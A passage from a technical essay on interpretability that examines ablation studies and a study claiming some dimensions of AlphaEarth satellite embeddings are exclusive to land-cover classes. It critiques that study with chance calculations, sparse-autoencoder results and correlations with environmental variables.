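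The worst-affected class can show a large loss by chance, because it is picked from many classes. Suppose removing a unit flips 2% of the results at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, the loss for a single class would typically vary by about 1 point, so the largest of 365 losses would be about 3 points. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which should produce the same kind of noise. Removing single units still did more damage to the worst-affected classes, so picking the worst of many classes does not fully explain the large losses. This also supports the earlier evidence that AlexNet's axes are privileged.

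The bed unit is better described as a shared unit with one clear meaning than as an exclusive unit, because removing it harmed at least two classes. A unit's selectivity also does not reliably identify the class that its removal will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of units in networks it had not seen, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

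Classes also depended on groups of units. Repeatedly removing whichever unit did the most damage to a chosen class lowered performance on that class by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none. In that study, a network that lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original performance after further training. The training could adjust the rest of the network, but a user of a published embedding cannot do this.

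Removing selective units cannot show whether a network needed to develop them, because training has already adapted the rest of the network to them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all units outside the output layer. They trained 20 copies of the network at each setting.

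In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by only about 2%.

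The penalty could have shifted selectivity from single units to weighted mixtures of units instead of reducing it. To check, the researchers searched for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. The penalty had reduced this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. These layers may therefore have kept class information in mixtures of units while single units became less selective.

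These results show that good image classification does not require highly class-selective units. They are consistent with the result for the bed unit, because one network can rely on a unit that a differently trained network would not need. They also concern classifiers trained on fixed classes, whereas AlphaEarth learned without the land-cover labels that analysts later use to test it.

### Deleting half of a text embedding

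In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed random dimensions from the embeddings themselves. They tested six text-embedding models on 14 retrieval tasks, which involve finding relevant documents, and 12 classification tasks, repeating each random deletion ten times. With half of the dimensions removed, the embeddings kept about 95% of their original performance on classification and 90% on retrieval, and it made little difference which half was removed. The benchmark that supplied the classification tasks normally fits a new classifier to each set of embeddings, so the classification results probably show the effect of removal with retraining.

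The researchers then deleted one dimension at a time. For the model E5-large, deleting any one of 430 of its 1,024 dimensions improved average classification performance. They call these "degrading dimensions" and suggest that random deletion does little harm because it removes helpful and harmful dimensions together. But almost all the scores were between 0.7140 and 0.7146, so some of the apparent gains may be noise. Deleting only the degrading dimensions provided stronger evidence, since it improved retrieval for some models and otherwise usually did less harm than ordinary deletion.

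*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) instead attributes similar results to redundancy. Takeshita and colleagues had earlier found no strong relationship between the average correlation among dimensions and the effect of deleting half of them. That is evidence against explaining the robustness by near copies, but many weak, nearly uncorrelated signals can also produce it. Suppose two equally common categories differ by 0.1875 standard deviations in each of 1,024 dimensions, and the noise in each dimension is independent and normally distributed. The best classifier is 99.9% accurate with all the dimensions and 98.3% accurate with any half of them. Deleting a single dimension lowers accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so a table of the damage from each deletion would be almost empty even though no dimension is harmful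 or a copy of another.

Small average losses also do not rule out exclusive dimensions. One of the classification tasks sorts bank customers' requests into 77 categories. If the categories were equally common, misclassifying every request in one of them would lower accuracy by only 1.3 points. Detecting an exclusive dimension would require the results for each category, as it did with the bed unit.

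Robustness to deletion has limits. One experiment deleted half of the numbers in the final internal representation of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, along with the matching weights in its output layer, without retraining the model. It kept 97% of its performance on one reading comprehension test, but its accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 76% to about 1%. The model uses the shortened representation for every word it generates, so small errors can accumulate over a long answer.

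Matryoshka training teaches a model to produce embeddings that still work after users remove the last dimensions, so the order of the dimensions matters. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used this method. Ordinary embeddings almost always performed better until the researchers had removed about 80% of the dimensions, after which the Matryoshka versions did better. Matryoshka training also concentrated variation in the earliest dimensions, so single dimensions in these embeddings are less interchangeable.

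### Removing category-specific units

In recent studies of whole models, the damage from removing units was concentrated but seldom confined to one category. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Removing it chiefly lowered accuracy for several feline categories. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) suppressed the 10% of units in a vision encoder that were most selective for faces, and concluded that face recognition depended specifically on them. Artificially activating face-selective units also biased the model towards detecting faces in other images.

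Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied a pretrained audio model with a linear classifier on top. They selected 22 neurons that were active mainly for angry and happy speech. Setting these to 0 lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. But when they removed 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, the main effect they reported was an improvement for country and pop, which they attributed to the classifier having relied too heavily on these neurons. Removing the same number of random neurons had no effect on the music results and caused smaller, scattered changes for emotions. Removing neurons can therefore improve results for some categories, and the categories that change most need not be those the neurons respond to.

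In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built a much larger damage table from 46 tasks in six language models. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, replaced those neurons' values with values from an altered version of the problem, and tested the model on every other task. The average losses in accuracy were as follows.

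| Source of the removed neurons | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each group of neurons looks close to exclusive when four broad categories are used, but the same neurons are clearly shared when each of the 46 tasks is its own category. Removing the neurons chosen for one task also harms similar tasks.

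The effect of removal also depends on the size of the parts removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the parts of five language models that were important for each of six tasks, then compared the damage to a task from removing its own parts with the average damage from removing those of the other tasks. Removing a task's own parts did 29.4 percentage points more damage when the parts were single neurons, but only 0.7 points more when they were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. These larger parts were necessary for most of the tasks, since removing them did more harm than removing the same number of random parts of the same type, but they were not specific to any one task.

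Li and Subramani also removed only the larger parts that belonged to one task's set and not to another's. For five of the six tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, since removing its parts cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A part's presence on only one category's list of important parts is therefore weak evidence that it is exclusive to that category. The same is true of AlphaEarth dimensions that appear in only one category's minimum subset, until someone measures how removing them affects the other categories.

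## What did the method find in AlphaEarth's satellite embeddings?

In March 2026, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues released the most detailed attempt so far to sort AlphaEarth's dimensions by the categories they track. They asked which dimensions a classifier needs to recognise each type of land cover. Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, had already linked single dimensions to continuous quantities such as temperature, rainfall and elevation. The numbers below come from the March version of the Benavides-Martínez study, which was later revised and published in *IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing*.

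### The experiments

The labels came from WorldCover 2020, a European Space Agency map that assigns each ten-metre square to one of eleven land-cover classes, such as tree cover, cropland or permanent water. Each experiment covered one class in one rectangular area. The researchers ranked the dimensions by MDI and looked for the minimum subset for that class. They ran more than 130,000 of these experiments around the world, using four tree-based algorithms and eight measures of performance.

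For each class, they averaged the results over all the experiments and found the smallest number of dimensions that kept 98% of the full embedding's performance. That number can still be too small for some areas. For example, if two dimensions keep 100% of the performance in nine areas out of ten and 80% in the tenth, the average is 98%.

They chose 98% on the grounds that the last 2% is within WorldCover's own error. This is only partly convincing, because the full and reduced classifiers learn from the same labels, so errors in the map affect both. Both are also scored against that map, so a 2% loss could mean that the reduced classifier is worse at recognising the class, or only that it is worse at reproducing the map's mistakes.

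Using four algorithms makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but all four build decision trees. This choice makes sense for mapping because Google describes the embeddings as well suited to tree-based classifiers. However, a linear classifier, which can combine many dimensions at once, might rely on different dimensions.

WorldCover is also not completely independent of what AlphaEarth learned. Benson and colleagues explain that Google trained the model to reconstruct label maps as well as satellite measurements. *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* (Renninger, 2026) reports that one of these maps showed land cover in the United States. The map's influence was probably limited, since it covered only the 48 contiguous states and counted for less in training than the satellite measurements. Training on this map makes it less surprising that the embedding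 contains land-cover information, but gives no reason to expect that information along single coordinates, since the decoders do not favour any axis.

### Twenty exclusive dimensions

Water needed only two dimensions, while the shrubland class and the moss and lichen class needed twelve each. The table lists how many dimensions each class needed and which of them no other class needed.

| Class | Dimensions in the set | Exclusive dimensions |
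|---|---|---|
| Permanent water | 2 | A64 |
| Mangroves | 4 | A05, A27 |
| Built-up | 5 | A09, A35 |
| Snow and ice | 5 | none |
| Tree cover | 6 | A16, A23 |
| Herbaceous wetland | 7 | A04, A11, A25, A29 |
| Cropland | 8 | A12, A50 |
| Bare or sparse vegetation | 10 | A63 |
| Grassland | 10 | A41 |
| Moss and lichen | 12 | A44, A57 |
| Shrubland | 12 | A18, A21, A26 |

The researchers' list of set sizes leaves out snow and ice, but their tables link five dimensions to that class.

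Of the dimensions, 20 are exclusive to one class, 11 belong to two classes, 9 to three and 3 to four. The researchers call the exclusive dimensions "specialists" and the shared ones low-, mid- or high-generalists, depending on the number of classes. For example, A28 is a low-generalist shared by grassland and tree cover. The remaining 21 dimensions are not in any class's set. The researchers suggest that these may hold information that has little to do with land cover, such as atmospheric conditions, or land-cover signals too weak for the experiments to detect.

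In their tables, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues list 20 exclusive dimensions and 23 shared ones at the 98% threshold, which does not support their claim that exclusive dimensions predominate.

Anyone using these labels also needs to check the numbering, because the researchers number the dimensions from A01 to A64, while Google's dataset numbers them from A00 to A63. If the order is otherwise the same, the researchers' A64 is Google's A63. A user who looked for buildings with Google's A09 and A35 would then get the dimensions the researchers call A10 and A36, both of which the study links to bare ground and wetland but not to built-up land.

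### How the researchers chose the members of each set

The size of a set and its members were calculated separately. The size calculation used each experiment's own ranking, so the top two dimensions for water in one area could differ from the top two in another. To choose the members, the researchers counted how often each dimension ranked in the top two across 10,000 runs per class. They then added the most frequent dimensions until the set was full, with two for water and twelve for shrubland.

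The named set for water is A62 and A64. A64 was in the top two in only about 14% of the water runs, so the two-dimension classifier used a different pair in roughly 86% or more of them. The finding that two dimensions are enough for water is therefore mostly evidence about other pairs. The researchers do not report training a classifier in every area on A62 and A64, or on any other class's named set.

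A named set could fail such a test if different dimensions identify the same category in different areas. Suppose, for example, that dimensions a and b identify water in 60% of areas, and c and d identify it in the other 40%. Each run would need only two dimensions, and a and b would be selected most often, so they would become the named set. A classifier restricted to a and b would fail in 40% of areas, and a map of the whole world would need all four. AlphaEarth's dimensions may overlap enough for the named sets to do nearly as well as each area's own selection, but this needs a direct test.

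Some variation between areas is expected because the classifier's task changes with the surroundings. The best dimensions for separating a lake from desert may differ from those for separating a lake from flooded grassland.

Counting only the top two positions causes another problem for the larger sets. If a dimension ranked third in every shrubland run, every twelve-dimension shrubland classifier would use it, but its count would be zero and it would not be in shrubland's named set. A dimension that ranked first in 15% of areas and last everywhere else could easily be in the set.

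The researchers write that the 21 dimensions without a class were in no minimum subset in any of the experiments, but the counts show only that these dimensions are in none of the eleven named sets. A dimension can be in a run's minimum subset without being in the named set for that class. Dimension A03, for example, is not in the named set for water, but it was among the top two dimensions in 6.6% of the water runs. It was part of the minimum subset in every one of those runs that needed at least two dimensions.

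Near copies, such as d1 and d2 in the toy embedding, can also get different labels even with a large number of runs. If d1 came second for cats in 5,040 of 10,000 runs and d2 in 4,960, the procedure would put d1 in the set for cats and leave out d2.

### How the length of the list affects the labels

The counts behind the labels are more informative than the labels. If the rankings were random, each of the 64 dimensions would be in the top two in 2/64, or 3.1%, of the runs. With 10,000 independent runs, chance would rarely move that figure by more than half a percentage point. The real runs are not fully independent because nearby areas resemble each other, but A64's 14% is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

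For A03 and A04, the label depends on how many places each class has in its set.

| Dimension | Class | Runs in which it was in the top two | Places in the class's set | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A03 | Water | 6.6% | 2 | no |
| A03 | Cropland | 5.6% | 8 | yes |
| A04 | Wetland | 10.9% | 7 | yes |
| A04 | Snow and ice | 7.8% | 5 | no |

A03 was in the top two more often for water than for cropland, but it counts for cropland and not for water because cropland has eight places to fill and water has two. A03 also counts for grassland, shrubland, and snow and ice. A04 is labelled exclusive to wetland, although it was in the top two for snow and ice two and a half times as often as expected by chance. By this measure, that link is stronger than the one between A03 and cropland.

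Benavides-Martínez and colleagues argue that their labels are better than labels based on an arbitrary importance cut-off, because they choose each set of dimensions by demonstrated classification performance. Performance does determine the size of each set, but the dimensions are still ranked by MDI, which has its own biases. The size of the set also acts as a cut-off that differs between classes. To be included, a dimension had to rank in the top two in at least 6.6% of runs for water and at least 7.8% for snow and ice, while 5.6% was enough for cropland. With a 5% cut-off for every class, A04 would be shared.

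As a result, the method links classes that are harder to recognise to more dimensions. It links water to two because two are enough to find it. Many more of the 64 dimensions may respond to water, and some of them may be labelled exclusive to another class.

### How many exclusive dimensions would chance produce?

Finding 20 exclusive dimensions out of 64 is little evidence of specialisation without a comparison, and the study does not provide one. The following calculation uses only the study's set sizes to estimate how many dimensions would be exclusive if every class picked its dimensions at random.

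Suppose that class c picks k_c of the 64 dimensions, independently of the other classes. The probability that it does not pick a given dimension is 1 − k_c/64. The expected number of dimensions that no class picks is therefore

U = 64 × ∏ (1 − k_c/64),

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all eleven classes. For a dimension to be exclusive to class c, that class must pick it and the other ten must not. This replaces one factor in the product, 1 − k_c/64, with k_c/64. Adding up the results for all classes gives the expected number of exclusive dimensions:

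E = U × Σ k_c/(64 − k_c).

The set sizes are 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 12 and 12. They give U = 16.4, and the sum in the second formula is 1.47, so E = 24.1. Extending the calculation to shared dimensions gives the rest of the table.

| Number of classes a dimension belongs to | Expected from random sets | Found in AlphaEarth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4 | 21 |
| 1 (exclusive) | 24.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 11 |
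| 3 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 4 or more | 1.8 | 3 |

The study found 20 exclusive dimensions and 23 shared ones. Random sets would produce about 24 and 23.5 on average. The standard deviation for the exclusive count would be about 3.8, so 20 is an ordinary result. The set sizes allowed any exclusive count from 0 to 62, so they did not force it to be close to the random average.

The number of exclusive dimensions is therefore not evidence that AlphaEarth has specialised dimensions. The number also depends heavily on the threshold. If a stricter threshold doubled the size of every set, random sets would produce only about 12 exclusive dimensions and leave about 3 unused.

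The number of unused dimensions is more unusual. AlphaEarth has 21, nearly two standard deviations above the expected 16.4 (the standard deviation is about 2.5). More dimensions than expected also belong to three or more classes. Both differences would make sense if some dimensions were useful for land cover in general and others were not, since several classes would then share the same dimensions.

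The same formula gives the number of exclusive dimensions each class would be expected to have if the sets were random. Wetland has more than expected (four versus 2.0), as do mangroves (two versus 1.1) and built-up land (two versus 1.4). Grassland and bare ground have fewer (one each versus 3.0), as does the moss and lichen class (two versus 3.8). These differences fit the idea that distinctive classes have their own dimensions while similar classes share theirs. The snow and ice class is an exception, with none versus an expected 1.4. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the pattern is only a hypothesis to test on other data.

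This does not mean that the rankings were random. The link between A64 and water is far stronger than chance would produce. The calculation compares only how many dimensions have each type of label, so it does not test whether a particular label is right or whether the classes that share a dimension have something in common.

The calculation also cannot show whether AlphaEarth's own axes have a special role in representing land cover. Testing that would require repeating the whole procedure on randomly rotated embeddings and comparing the number of exclusive dimensions and the strength of their links to classes.

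### The case for the labels

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues base their case partly on the large number of experiments. They found consistent patterns worldwide, and the number of dimensions each category needs mostly makes sense. Water looks very different from everything else on land and needs two dimensions. Shrubland, which blends into both grassland and forest, needs twelve.

They also looked for a link between set size and how much a class varies in appearance, measured as the variation across the bands of 100 satellite images per class. They write that more variable classes need more dimensions. But built-up land, which mixes roofs, roads and other surfaces, is among the most variable classes and needs only five, while grassland needs ten. A class's resemblance to other classes seems to explain set size better than its internal variation does.

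The researchers suggest a physical reason for each exclusive dimension. Water absorbs nearly all near-infrared and shortwave-infrared light. Built-up areas contain artificial materials that reflect shortwave infrared strongly and return a strong radar signal. Mangroves have a dense evergreen canopy and grow in salt water on the coast.

These explanations give good reasons for a model to represent the classes, but they are weak evidence about the particular dimensions. If A20 had ranked highest for water instead of A64, the same explanation would have fitted A20. The explanations would be stronger evidence if they predicted something checkable, such as how A64 should change when a reservoir dries up. MDI does not show whether A64 is high or low over water.

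Some of the explanations are also doubtful. The researchers explain A63's link to bare ground by saying that no other class has so little vegetation all year round, but permanent snow and open water have even less. Snow and ice are also among the most uniform classes in satellite images and look very different from most other land. By the same kind of reasoning, they should have at least one exclusive dimension, but they have none.

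The researchers call the labels approximations that depend on the task. They note that the importance scores may also depend on the algorithm and the data distribution. A threshold other than 98% would produce different sets and possibly different labels, and they recommend studying how much the results would change. They also acknowledge that they have not checked their interpretations against measured physical variables.

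They also warn that a dimension's role may change within a single region. Where there are only a few types of land cover, the classifier has less to separate, so a dimension that is important worldwide may be no more useful than any other. Work on the United States that Renninger cites is another reason for caution, since it found that AlphaEarth's embeddings vary along substantially different directions in different places.

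The labels do not necessarily conflict with the warning against interpreting single bands, which Google's *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* repeats, because a dimension can help a classifier find water in many places without standing for water. The study provides evidence that A64 helps in this way, but calling it a specialist in permanent water suggests that it stands for water.

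### Does a small set mean that the other dimensions are redundant?

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the embedding is substantially redundant, because between 2 and 12 of its 64 dimensions are enough for any one class. Renninger agrees that this suggests redundancy but does not consider it proof, and points out that the result applies only to a very simple set of categories.

The experiments show that a classifier for water needs only two of the 64 dimensions. The other 62 may repeat what those two hold, or they may hold information about other things. A dimension that tracked only elevation, for example, might be of little use for finding water but still hold information that no other dimension has. Removing the best two dimensions and searching again, as Gurnee and colleagues recommend, would help to separate these explanations. If a second pair worked nearly as well for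 water, that would be good evidence of redundancy.

A simple set of categories can leave out much of the variation in built-up land. WorldCover has one class for it, and five dimensions are enough to identify that class. Renninger sampled embeddings from 1,000 cities and divided each city into four standard degrees of urbanisation, from suburbs to the urban centre. Differences between these zones accounted for only 8.9% of the variation within cities, and the rest was within the zones. Some of that variation may be noise, but an analyst who kept only the five built-up dimensions could lose much of the embedding's information about differences between neighbourhoods.

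Evidence from AlphaEarth's development also suggests that the 64 dimensions are not mostly spare. Brown and colleagues tested versions with 32 to 256 dimensions. Renninger notes that the tasks with the most detailed categories, such as crop types, European land use and American tree types, benefited from more dimensions and less noise than the released model has. The developers changed the noise along with the number of dimensions, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, if a dozen dimensions held nearly all the useful information, going beyond 64 should have made little difference.

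### Using the labels in practice

The researchers recommend using the small sets to save time and storage. A minimum subset cut classification time by 20% to 80%, depending on the class, and they estimate that keeping fewer dimensions could reduce the data by up to 90%. Savings this large are realistic only for someone mapping one class. The eleven named sets contain 43 different dimensions between them, so using them to map all the classes would save only about a third of the data.

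The paper also suggests that people who monitor cities prioritize A09 and A35, and that coastal managers focus on A05 and A27 for mangroves. These pairs include only the dimensions exclusive to each category. On average, a classifier needed five dimensions for built-up land and four for mangroves, even though it could choose the best ones for each area. Two fixed dimensions would therefore probably fall short of the 98% threshold. Users are likely to do better by re-ranking the dimensions on local data, or by keeping all 64 as Google advises.

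A further proposal is to watch the shared dimensions for early signs of deforestation or land degradation. The experiments did not test this, because they used a land-cover map for a single year. Comparing years is also difficult because embeddings fluctuate. Between 2017 and 2024, the average embedding of a typical city in Renninger's sample moved by about 11.5 degrees a year, but the net movement was only 1.9 degrees a year because most of the changes later reversed. Changes in the satellites caused some of the movement. After the loss of the radar satellite Sentinel-1B, embeddings became less varied within cities, and the drop was 4.1 percentage points larger in the 159 cities that lost one of their two radar viewing directions than in the 841 that kept both. Renninger measured whole embeddings of cities, and single dimensions over forests may behave differently. But anyone using a shared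 dimension as an early warning would first need to rule out a change in the satellites.

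## Do other tests of the same embeddings agree?

The 20 exclusive dimensions come from a test of which dimensions a classifier picks first. Other researchers have compared AlphaEarth's dimensions directly with maps and measurements of the land and found that a typical dimension tracks many things at once.

### Twelve concept groups per dimension

Benson and colleagues scored every AlphaEarth dimension against 14 published maps of land cover, soils, landforms, roads and other features. Several maps have their own "forest" or "water" class, so the researchers sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups. The water group, for example, includes lakes, rivers and ports.

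For each class, they drew up to 2,500 pixels inside it and the same number outside it, and calculated each dimension's folded AUROC. They counted a dimension as aligned with a class if it scored at least 0.65, and with a group if it aligned with any class in that group.

The median dimension aligned with 12 of the 20 groups. The researchers also looked for the most specific dimension for each of 13 groups, and even these aligned with a median of 8 groups. By this test, few, if any, dimensions can be exclusive.

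The cut-off is lenient. If a dimension's values inside and outside a class follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.65 means the two averages differ by about 0.55 standard deviations. The best threshold on such a dimension would label only 61% of a balanced sample correctly. A stricter cut-off would link each dimension to fewer groups. Large groups are also easier to match because a dimension only has to match one class in the group, and the soil group contains 30 soil types.

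Chance does not explain the overlap, since the random error in an AUROC from 2,500 pixels in each group is less than 0.01. The small leftover score for cats on d4 in the toy embedding doesn't explain it either, because with 20 equally common categories that score would be only about 0.53.

Geography probably explains part of it. Benson and colleagues found that, for the median dimension, two pixels must be 1,240 km apart before the correlation between their values falls to about 0.37. A dimension that changes so gradually may separate the tropics from the far north, and would then align with rainforest, tropical soils and Arctic mosses without responding to any of them in particular. Some groups, such as peat soils and wetlands, also occur in the same places. The count of 12 therefore shows that a dimension is informative about many groups, but not that the model stores 12 separate concepts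 in it.

Principal components aligned with a median of 9 groups, so changing to the axes of greatest variance removed only some of the sharing.

### What a sparse autoencoder changes

Benson and colleagues then tried to replace the 64 dimensions with more specific features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It first calculates one number for each direction on the list,

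z = S(We + c),

where e is the embedding, W and c are learned weights and constants, and S sets most of the results to 0. Each number is called a feature, and a feature is active when its number is not 0. The SAE then rebuilds the embedding as

ê = b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M,

where the a's are the directions and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce the squared error |e − ê|². The main experiments used 1,024 directions, of which about 16 were active for each pixel. The hope is that when only a few features can be active at once, each will specialise in one recurring pattern.

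The toy embedding shows how sparsity can favour exclusive features. Let b be the embedding of a bicycle, so that bicycles need no active features. An SAE could add an "animal" direction for cats, "animal" and "large" for horses, and "large" and "lorry" for lorries. If the four categories are equally common, this uses 1.25 active features per input on average. Another SAE could have one direction each for cats, horses and lorries, which uses only 0.75. Both rebuild every embedding perfectly, but the second is sparser. Each of its features is exclusive to one category, although d1 and d3 are still shared.

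The researchers trained three kinds of SAE on AlphaEarth. One was a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first 205 directions must also rebuild the embedding alone. It had 672 live features, meaning those that separated at least one class slightly better than chance. Of these, 88% aligned with at most one concept group, but that figure includes the 80% that aligned with none. Only 8% aligned with exactly one. A feature that aligns with no group may track something missing from the maps, or nothing that a person would name.

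To test whether the specificity came from the learned directions, Benson and colleagues trained an SAE with a decoder frozen at 1,024 random directions. They trained only the encoder, which decides which directions to use. Of the 974 live features, 89% aligned with at most one group, and 234 aligned with at least one, compared with 136 for the Matryoshka SAE. Since the random directions weren't trained to match anything, the low number of groups per feature must come mainly from sparsity.

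The AUROC formula shows why. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of a class's pixels and never active outside the class. An active member outranks every non-member, and an inactive member ties with all of them, so the AUROC is

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2.

To reach an AUROC of 0.65, the feature must be active on at least 30% of the class. But with 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of all pixels. If all of those pixels were cropland, and cropland covered 10% of the land, the feature would be active on about 16% of cropland and its AUROC would be only 0.58. The test would count it as aligned with no class, even though it is active only on cropland.

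Learning the directions made the reconstruction much more accurate. The table shows how much of AlphaEarth's variance each method left unexplained when it used about 16 numbers per pixel. BatchTopK, another of the three SAEs, keeps the largest feature values across a batch of pixels.

| Method | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 2.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 3.0% |
| Each pixel's own 16 largest principal components | 12% |
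| SAE with frozen random directions | 22% |
| The same 16 principal components for every pixel | 30% |

The third row shows that much of the SAEs' advantage over ordinary principal components comes from choosing different components for different pixels.

The trained SAEs did score better on two other measures, which assess whether the places where a feature is strongly active look alike and lie close together. But the random directions achieved 69% to 87% of the trained SAEs' advantage over a feature that is equally active everywhere. A high specificity score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, unless it is clearly better than the score for random directions.

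Single dimensions of the original embedding were also better detectors than single SAE features. The specific dimensions selected for the 13 groups had an average folded AUROC of 0.84 for their own group, compared with 0.75 for the selected Matryoshka features. With a cut-off of 0.60, 151 of 159 map classes had at least one original dimension that detected them, more than with the features of any SAE. Someone who needs a single number to find a category may do better with a shared dimension than with a specific feature that misses most of the category.

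Some SAE features that seemed to divide woody vegetation into types may instead mark parts of the world. One was active mainly in the wet tropics, another in dry savanna and a third in northern conifer forest. But when the researchers used features to divide all the forest patches, the result matched maps of biomes and natural vegetation no better than random divisions into compact regions did.

Benson and colleagues also tested whether sparse features could reduce the danger in their earlier example, where one dimension encodes both water and trees. They predicted canopy height in places unlike the training data and checked whether distance from the training pixels indicated where errors would be large. Distances between SAE features indicated this better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 of 88 tests. However, an untrained random sparse code improved the results just as much, and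 the SAE did not help when they predicted elevation instead.

### Other satellite embeddings

The results for Tessera, a separate satellite model, were similar. It represents each ten-metre pixel with 128 numbers, which it calculates from a year of radar and optical measurements of that pixel alone.

| Measure | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Median groups per original dimension | 12 | 9 |
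| Median groups per principal component | 9 | 4 |
| Matryoshka features aligned with at most one group | 88% | 93% |
| Random-decoder features aligned with at most one group | 89% | 97% |

Learning the directions again paid off in reconstruction, leaving about 8% of Tessera's variance unexplained, compared with 47% for the random decoder.

Tessera's training discourages correlations between dimensions, but a dimension can still track more than one category. For example, d1 and d3 in the toy embedding are uncorrelated when the four categories are equally common, yet each separates two categories from the other two. Heavy sharing also occurs in models other than AlphaEarth. The median dimension aligned with 7 groups in OlmoEarth and 6 in MMEarth.

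### Links to climate, vegetation and soil

A dimension may track a continuous quantity, such as rainfall, that helps distinguish several categories. Rahman's *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* compared all 64 dimensions with 26 environmental variables, using 12.1 million samples from the contiguous United States between 2017 and 2023. The resulting "dimension dictionary" lists the main variable for each dimension.

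Thirty-four dimensions correlate strongly with at least one variable (rank correlation above 0.5 in absolute value). But the dictionary's main entry for a dimension is often one of several close candidates. Dimension A57 has a correlation of 0.78 with annual precipitation, but also 0.76 with leaf area, 0.74 with dew point and −0.70 with elevation, so calling it "the rain dimension" would overstate how much precipitation stands out. A40 has a correlation of 0.78 with daytime surface temperature and −0.78 with organic carbon in the soil.

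Rahman chose each dimension's main variable in three ways: by correlation, by permutation importance in a random forest, and by how sensitive a transformer's predictions were to the dimension. According to the abstract, all three methods agree on the strongest relationships. In the detailed results, however, correlation and the random forest chose the same variable for only 11 of the 64 dimensions, and the three methods never all agreed. That is still well above the two or three matches expected if both methods chose among the 26 variables at random. Those 11 labels therefore have some support, but most of the others depend on which method is used.

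El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, made a similar comparison on Moroccan farmland. They correlated each dimension with the averages, extremes and timing of three years of satellite measurements. Dimension A49 had a correlation of 0.73 with average vegetation greenness. A38 had a correlation of −0.72 with a moisture index and 0.68 with a bare-soil index, and A25 had a correlation of 0.71 with a radar signal that depends on plant canopy structure.

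The researchers warn that these are statistical associations and do not give any dimension a unique physical meaning. Their classifiers also give reason for caution, because the dimensions that influenced them most were not among those with the strongest physical correlations. The most influential were A56, A54 and A52 for land cover and crops, and A13, A47 and A35 for types of irrigation. The dimension that best tracks greenness on its own therefore need not be the one a crop classifier relies on most.

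These links can be compared with the exclusive labels from the land-cover study. Rahman and El Moussaoui and colleagues use Google's numbering, so their number for each dimension should be one lower than the land-cover study's. If so, several dimensions with exclusive labels also track something much broader.

| Google's number | Number in the land-cover study | Labelled exclusive to | Correlation found elsewhere |
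|---|---|---|---|
| A25 | A26 | shrubland | canopy radar signal, 0.71 (Morocco) |
| A26 | A27 | mangroves | tree cover, −0.74 (United States) |
| A40 | A41 | grassland | daytime surface temperature, 0.78 (United States) |
| A49 | A50 | cropland | vegetation greenness, 0.73 (Morocco) |

A26, the mangrove dimension, is the clearest case. In the contiguous United States, mangroves grow only on a few southern coasts, so they cannot account for a correlation with tree cover across the country. A26 evidently carries information about trees in general. A classifier could still rank it first for mangroves, because they often grow beside open water and marsh, and a dimension that tracks trees would distinguish them from both. The classifiers for ordinary tree cover may have ranked other dimensions higher, which would keep A26 out of that category's set.

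The water dimension is harder to judge. In Rahman's data, Google's A63, which the land-cover study calls A64, had the pattern of correlations that was least stable from year to year. This does not rule out a special link with water, because none of the 26 variables in that data measures open water.

### Concept directions that turn

A label based on the whole United States may also fail in a particular region. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, studied how the dimensions relate to one another in the same data. They first calculated the participation ratio,

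(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

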